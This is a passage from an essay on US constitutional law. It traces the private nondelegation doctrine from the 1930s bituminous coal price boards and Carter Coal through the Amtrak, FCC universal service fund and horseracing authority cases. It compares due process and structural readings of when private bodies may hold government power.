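The commission's early work went badly. Fisher and James (1955) recount in *Chronological Summary of Action Taken under the Bituminous Coal Act of 1937* that producers of 96 percent of the country's bituminous coal had joined the code by the end of June 1937. In August the commission told the boards to coordinate their prices, which meant adjusting them so that coals from different districts could compete fairly in the same market. By October the boards clearly would not manage it, so the commission took over. It put minimum prices into effect in December and January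 without holding final hearings.

Railroads, the city of Cleveland and other buyers objected to the minimum prices. On February 11, 1938, a federal appeals court in Washington barred the commission from enforcing the prices against several of these buyers, because the commission had not given them the hearing the act required. More injunctions followed that month. Some buyers now had to pay the minimum prices and others did not, so the commission revoked all the prices as of February 25.

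These cases were about the commission's own procedure, and the injunctions did not rest on a finding that the boards had too much power. But hearings also matter to the subordination test, because they let buyers and rival producers point out a self-serving proposal before it becomes law.

The commission started again with new cost figures and a detailed survey of where coal went. It again asked the boards to coordinate their prices, but only six of the twenty-two succeeded, and it took over the rest. The boards probably found it hard to agree to prices that would send their customers to other districts' mines. In July 1939, after complaints in Congress about quarrels, patronage and inefficiency, the commission's work passed to a new Bituminous Coal Division in the Department of the Interior.

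The agency had real control over prices at this stage. *Development of Coordinated Minimum Prices* (Fisher and James 1955) shows how its staff worked out a price for Philadelphia. They started with a fine grade of coal from eastern Pennsylvania, priced at $2.05 a ton at the mine, and added $2.52 for rail freight, which made the delivered price $4.57. They then priced two competing coals of the same size at $4.52, partly because those coals gave less heat. The final hearings ran for about six months in Washington after an earlier session in Denver, and the examiners' report was 2,800 pages long. The division's director and then the Secretary of the Interior made changes before the prices took effect on October 1, 1940.

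The boards still had considerable influence. Fisher and James (1955), in *Development of Proposed Minimum Prices*, report that their producer members were usually company officers or senior executives who knew the local coals well. The boards or their committees sorted each district's coals into grades and proposed the price differences. The final plan also largely used the market areas that the boards' representatives had chosen.

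Officials would have had difficulty checking much of this work against a formula. The act required prices to reflect "relative market value," but old invoices showed no consistent pattern, and Fisher and James quote two specialists who concluded that the standard rested largely on judgment and experience. The executives on the boards had more experience in the trade than most officials. The agency could override them, but it depended on them, and favoritism within a district would have been harder to spot than a dispute between districts.

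After October 1940 anyone who wanted a different price had to ask the division, which received 2,047 petitions for changes or new prices. The boards had to ask too, and a single August issue of the Federal Register (1941) lists relief that the division granted on petitions from five boards. The division also issued 198 orders telling producers to stop violations and expelled 139 producers from the code, though it later readmitted 69. Wartime demand for coal made enforcement easier because few producers needed to undercut the minimum. Congress let the act expire in August 1943.

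Government control therefore caused delay, and producers waited almost three and a half years after the 1937 act for minimum prices that lasted.

### What survived of Carter Coal

*Sunshine Anthracite* was a narrow retreat from *Carter Coal*. Congress had left part III(g) out of the new law, so the Court did not have to reconsider it. The Court also had no ruling on the merits of price rules to overturn, because the 1936 majority had never made one. By 1940 only McReynolds and Owen Roberts remained on the Court from that five-justice majority, and Roberts did not dissent.

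*Carter Coal*'s Commerce Clause ruling lasted less than five years. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937), the Court let Congress regulate labor relations at a steel manufacturer because a strike there could seriously disrupt interstate trade. *United States v. Darby* (1941) then upheld a federal minimum wage and limits on hours for workers who made goods for sale in other states. Justice Stone, who had dissented in *Carter Coal*, wrote for a unanimous Court that later decisions had limited that case's doctrine so far as it conflicted with the result in *Darby*.

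*Darby* did not affect the delegation ruling, because Congress had set the minimum wage in that case by statute and no employer was choosing a wage for its competitors. On the same day, in *Opp Cotton Mills v. Administrator*, the Court upheld another part of the wage law, which had committees of employers, workers and members of the public recommend higher minimums for particular industries. A federal official had to hold a hearing and approve a recommendation before it bound anyone.

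After 1941, Congress could regulate miners' wages directly or through an agency, and could let the industry take part. If it had passed part III(g) again, the delegation ruling would have been the main obstacle. Hughes had treated the ruling as good law in *Currin*, but he only had to explain why the tobacco vote was different. The Court did not have to decide in either *Currin* or *Sunshine Anthracite* whether Sutherland had been right about the coal majority, or whether his objection rested on due process or on the limits of Congress's power to delegate.

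## Where readings of the coal cases part

The large coal producers who could set wages under the 1935 act were private parties, and they stood to gain from the wages they chose. Sutherland objected to both facts without saying whether either alone would have made part III(g) invalid. Judges and scholars still disagree about that, and about how much control an agency must have before a private body counts as its subordinate.

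### Private power or self-interest

The American law professors Cary Coglianese and Alexander Volokh read *Carter Coal* as a due process decision about self-interested regulators. Sutherland's appeal to due process and his reliance on the zoning cases support this reading. In *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, Volokh also argues that the ordinary nondelegation doctrine treats public and private recipients of power alike. He says Congress must supply an intelligible principle in either case, and if it does, the doctrine does not bar a delegation merely because the recipient is private.

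Justice Samuel Alito argued from the Constitution's structure in his concurrence in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), a case about the passenger railroad Amtrak. The Constitution vests legislative power in Congress, executive power in the President and judicial power in the courts. An agency that writes rules under a statute can therefore claim to be carrying out the law, which is the executive's job. Alito reasoned that a private company cannot claim this, because the Constitution gives it no governmental power.

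In *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), a Sixth Circuit case about horseracing, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton added an argument about accountability. He wrote that a private entity is "not elected, nominated, removable, or impeachable," so giving it unchecked federal power undermines representative government.

Both readings condemn the coal majority. They disagree about bodies that are private or self-interested but not both.

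| Who has the final say | Due process reading | Structural reading |
|---|---|---|
| A disinterested private body | Allowed, if Congress supplies an intelligible principle | Forbidden |
| A public body that regulates its own competitors | Forbidden | Allowed, unless some other rule forbids it |

Suppose Congress let a private panel of retired engineers choose the height of railway drawbars. The engineers own no railway shares, and no official can overrule them. The panel is probably valid under the due process reading, but it is invalid under the structural reading. The Supreme Court's 1908 drawbar decision supports the due process reading, because the justices let a private association choose the height. A defender of the structural reading can reply that the height was only a technical detail, but would then be conceding that a private body may sometimes make the final decision.

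Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited Volokh's article in her concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Supreme Court case about telephone subsidies. She doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as an independent rule because she found nothing in the Constitution's text that bars every private delegation. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court, which Jackson joined, reads more like Alito's view. Kagan wrote that a law violates the doctrine when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern," wording that does not depend on anyone's financial interest.

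However, Kagan was describing a rule that no party had disputed. The government had also accepted in the Amtrak case that Congress cannot delegate regulatory power to a private entity, and both sides in the Sixth Circuit agreed to argue about whether the private body was subordinate. The existence of the structural rule has therefore rarely been challenged.

### Amtrak as a private company and as a public one

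The freight railroads' lawsuit over Amtrak is a useful test of the two readings, because the courts first treated Amtrak as private and then as public. Amtrak runs many of its trains on track that freight railroads own, so it competes with them for use of the track. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write joint standards for passenger service, including punctuality. If they could not agree, an arbitrator could set the standards. A freight railroad that made passenger trains late could face a federal investigation and have to pay damages to Amtrak.

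In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington held the scheme unconstitutional. It treated Amtrak as a private company, which is what the statute called it, and relied on the contrast with *Sunshine Anthracite*. The coal commission could change a district board's price on its own, but the Federal Railroad Administration could not issue a standard unless Amtrak agreed or an arbitrator sided with the agency. The court reasoned that private parties may help an agency write rules, but that Amtrak had as much power as the agency.

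The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government for this purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices relied on the fact that the political branches had created Amtrak, controlled its board, defined its mission and in practice set its budget. The President appointed most of its directors. The objection to private power no longer applied, but the Court left the railroads' due process claim to the appeals court.

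The railroads won again in 2016, when the appeals court held that the law violated due process because it let Amtrak regulate its competitors while federal law required Amtrak to operate as a for-profit business. Stricter punctuality standards could help Amtrak's trains at the expense of freight. The court relied on *Carter Coal*, where Sutherland had called public officials "presumptively disinterested," and reasoned that Amtrak's commercial mission overcame that presumption.

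The 2016 decision is good evidence that the self-interest objection does not depend on the delegate being private, since the railroads won although Amtrak was public. A critic could answer that Amtrak's directors, unlike a coal owner, would not personally keep the gains. But the mayor in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972) did not keep the money either, and the Supreme Court still found a due process violation because he judged traffic cases while responsible for village finances that depended heavily on fines. The comparison has a weakness, though, because courts usually demand more neutrality from someone who judges a single case than from someone who writes a general rule.

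In 2018 the appeals court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest of the law stand. Amtrak could no longer impose a standard if the railroad agency refused it. Control by a disinterested agency therefore cured the due process problem, much as it had cured the private lawmaking problem in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

None of this disproves the structural reading, because a court can forbid both self-interested public regulators and unsupervised private ones. The Supreme Court vacated the 2013 decision because Amtrak was public, without rejecting the rule that the appeals court had applied to private companies.

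### The telephone fund

*Consumers' Research* concerned a private body with much less power than Amtrak. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for it. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected expenses by the carriers' total expected revenue, and each carrier pays that percentage of its own expected revenue. The rate was 25.2 percent at the start of 2022 and nearly 37 percent by the spring of 2025.

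The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit corporation, prepares both figures. The group Consumers' Research argued that the company therefore set the rate, just as the large coal producers had set wages, but six justices disagreed.

Kagan noted that the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and will reconsider any of its actions from scratch if someone complains. To estimate revenue, the company adds up the carriers' own projections. Estimating expenses takes more effort, but the FCC's rules specify who is eligible for subsidies and how to calculate them. If a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what it means.

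The company must submit its expense figures at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews them, makes any changes it wants and publishes the rate. It then has 14 days to make further changes before the rate is "deemed approved." The challengers thought this phrase let the company's numbers take effect without a real decision by the FCC. Kagan replied that the FCC has already reviewed the numbers and set the rate by the time the 14 days begin.

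The challengers also complained that the FCC approved the company's figures almost automatically. Kagan answered that the number of rejections did not matter. Under *Sunshine Anthracite*, she wrote, it was enough that a recommendation could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given."

She gave a practical reason for not counting rejections. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before publishing them, so it and the FCC may settle disagreements in private. The FCC might also have little to correct because its rules leave the company few choices. A high approval rate could therefore reflect earlier oversight as easily as inattention.

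*Sunshine Anthracite* fits this reasoning but does not provide much evidence for it, since Douglas had no useful record of approvals to examine.

A coal commission could approve every price the large mines wanted and still satisfy Kagan's rule, as long as it had the power to refuse. A small mine could still argue that the prices violated the statute's standards or that the commission had not given good reasons for them. Those claims would at least concern a decision by an accountable official. But if courts accept weak reasons, the small mine is not much better off than it would have been under part III(g).

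The three dissenters, Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Alito, did not dispute the ruling on the private company, so no justice voted to hold its role unconstitutional. Gorsuch thought Congress had unconstitutionally given its taxing power to the FCC, and he saw no need to go further. In a footnote he observed that most of the company's directors represent groups with a financial stake in larger subsidies, including the carriers that receive payments for providing service, and that this might violate due process. That argument had succeeded against Amtrak, but the parties had not raised it and the Court did not consider it.

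The Supreme Court also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that two lawful delegations could be unlawful in combination. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had struck down the program because Congress gave broad power to the FCC and the FCC then relied on a private company. Kagan pointed out that in *Sunshine Anthracite*, Douglas had considered the coal industry's role separately from the guidance Congress gave the commission. He had seen no reason to consider them in combination if neither was a problem on its own.

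### Who writes the rules of horseracing

The FCC's company only made estimates, but the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority can investigate and punish people. Congress gave this private nonprofit corporation its powers in the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, which replaced differing state rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Authority drafts national rules and submits them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency.

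At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the act. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's choice. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held the act unconstitutional because the FTC lacked that power. Congress responded within weeks by allowing the FTC to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules.

Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, agreed for the Fifth Circuit that the amendment had solved the problem with rulemaking. The Authority still wrote the first draft, as the coal boards had. The Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion, and Sutton compared the FTC's new power with the coal commission's power to approve, reject or change a proposal.

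The two courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can open investigations, issue subpoenas, impose fines and suspensions, and sue in federal court to stop violations. It must hire another organization to enforce the doping rules, and it chose a private one. Anyone penalized can appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within an agency, and then to the FTC. The judge and the FTC can each consider the case afresh.

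### Review before or after the search

The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions on December 17, 2025. Oklahoma and the other plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, so they had to show that no enforcement under the act could be valid. Sutton gave the example of a jockey caught on camera overusing the whip. The Authority can prove that violation without a search or subpoena, and the FTC can review the penalty. In his view, one such case was enough to defeat the challenge.

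Sutton also relied on the FTC's power to write rules. The FTC could limit the Authority's investigations, give accused people free lawyers, or require its permission before any enforcement action. In September 2025, the Authority had proposed a rule requiring it to get FTC approval before issuing a subpoena or filing a lawsuit. Sutton thought the FTC's power to impose such controls mattered more than whether it had already used that power. He took from *Sunshine Anthracite* the description of private parties as "an aid" to the agency, and he saw no reason they could not help with enforcement as well as rulemaking.

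On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held the enforcement provisions invalid on their face. Duncan used the same subordination test but applied it to each step of enforcement. He found that the Authority could investigate, search, subpoena, charge and fine someone before the FTC had any part in the case, and although the FTC could cancel the fine later, it could not undo the search.

Duncan supported this with cases that had already reached the FTC. In one, by his account, the Authority's investigators questioned a woman in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for 48 months. She later settled, so the FTC never ruled on the penalty. In another case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him for 14 months,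 and the FTC declined to review the penalties.

The courts also describe the penalties differently. Sutton called them proposals that do not become final until the FTC has had a chance to review them. Duncan noted that a penalty takes effect at once unless the judge or the FTC agrees to suspend it. The difference matters because a jockey who wins an appeal cannot get back a season of races missed while waiting for the decision.

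*Sunshine Anthracite* supports Duncan on this point. A search or suspension affects its target immediately, so it is not much like a coal board's proposed price. The boards also had no comparable power to punish, so Douglas had no reason to address private enforcement.

Duncan's answer to the argument from rulemaking is more debatable. He held that the FTC cannot make a rule requiring advance approval of lawsuits, because the act authorizes the Authority to sue and gives the FTC no role in that decision. For deceptive sales of horses, by contrast, the act lets the Authority only recommend that the FTC take action. He inferred that Congress had deliberately given the Authority more independence elsewhere.

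Sutton read the same provisions differently. The act does not expressly make the Authority's enforcement power exclusive, and it allows the FTC to change the Authority's rules to ensure the "fair administration of the Authority." Those words can reasonably cover a rule about when the Authority may sue. Duncan accepted that the FTC could delay the start of new horseracing rules to give itself time to review them, but he argued that requiring advance approval of lawsuits, unlike a delay, would change the division of labor that Congress had written into the act.

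Securities regulation is a closer comparison than coal. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that disciplines stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sutton cited many decisions upholding this kind of arrangement. Duncan replied that those decisions did not address a challenge to private executive power, and that the SEC has more control over FINRA. The SEC can investigate and sue by itself, take away FINRA's role, and remove its directors for cause.

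In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel a firm from the industry before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A firm forced to close would gain little from winning its appeal later. Sutton saw this as a model for future horseracing cases, in which a court could block a particular penalty without striking down the whole system. His approach keeps more of the law in force, but a person may have to go through a search or an investigation before challenging it.

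Sutton left open whether the Authority may file lawsuits in federal court without the FTC's permission. The Authority had never done so, and the proposed rule might soon prevent it. He noted that at times in American history private lawyers regularly prosecuted crimes, which weakens the claim that only public officials may enforce the law. Duncan would probably base his reply on his discussion of the False Claims Act, which lets private persons sue on the government's behalf. The government can take over such a suit or have it dismissed, but the FTC has no such power over the Authority's lawsuits.

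### What each reading means for the Authority

The disagreement over facial challenges depends partly on the source of the rule in *Carter Coal*. If the Constitution bars unsupervised private bodies from exercising executive power, the violation occurs whenever the Authority opens a case, even against the jockey caught on film. Sutton accepted that some structural defects work this way, since an improperly appointed officer can never lawfully use the powers of the office. If the problem is instead unfairness to a particular person, a court would need to know who made the decision, what they stood to gain and what harm they caused.

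Duncan considered the due process claim separately and rejected it. The act bars officers of industry groups and people with a financial interest in the horses it covers from serving on the Authority's board. The horsemen's association had offered only biographies of board and committee members, which did not prove that any of them would profit from regulating others. The Fifth Circuit therefore found no unconstitutional self-interest, but still held the enforcement provisions invalid for lack of supervision. On Volokh's reading, the lack of supervision would not have been enough by itself to invalidate them.

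The Fifth Circuit ruled against the Authority because it was private, although nobody had proved that its directors were self-interested. Amtrak, by contrast, was public and lost in 2016 because it was self-interested.

One racetrack argued that the Authority was part of the government rather than private. Duncan disagreed because the Authority's founders had incorporated it under Delaware law before Congress passed the act, and because the government does not choose its board. If the Authority had been part of the government, the private nondelegation doctrine would not have applied, but the Constitution would have required the President, a court or a department head to appoint its directors.

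The State of Oklahoma (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the act's delegation of rulemaking and law-enforcement power violates the private nondelegation doctrine. The state filed its petition on May 15, and responses were due by August 28, according to the docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The federal government has separately asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Congressional Research Service reported that petitions from both cases were still pending on September 8, 2026.
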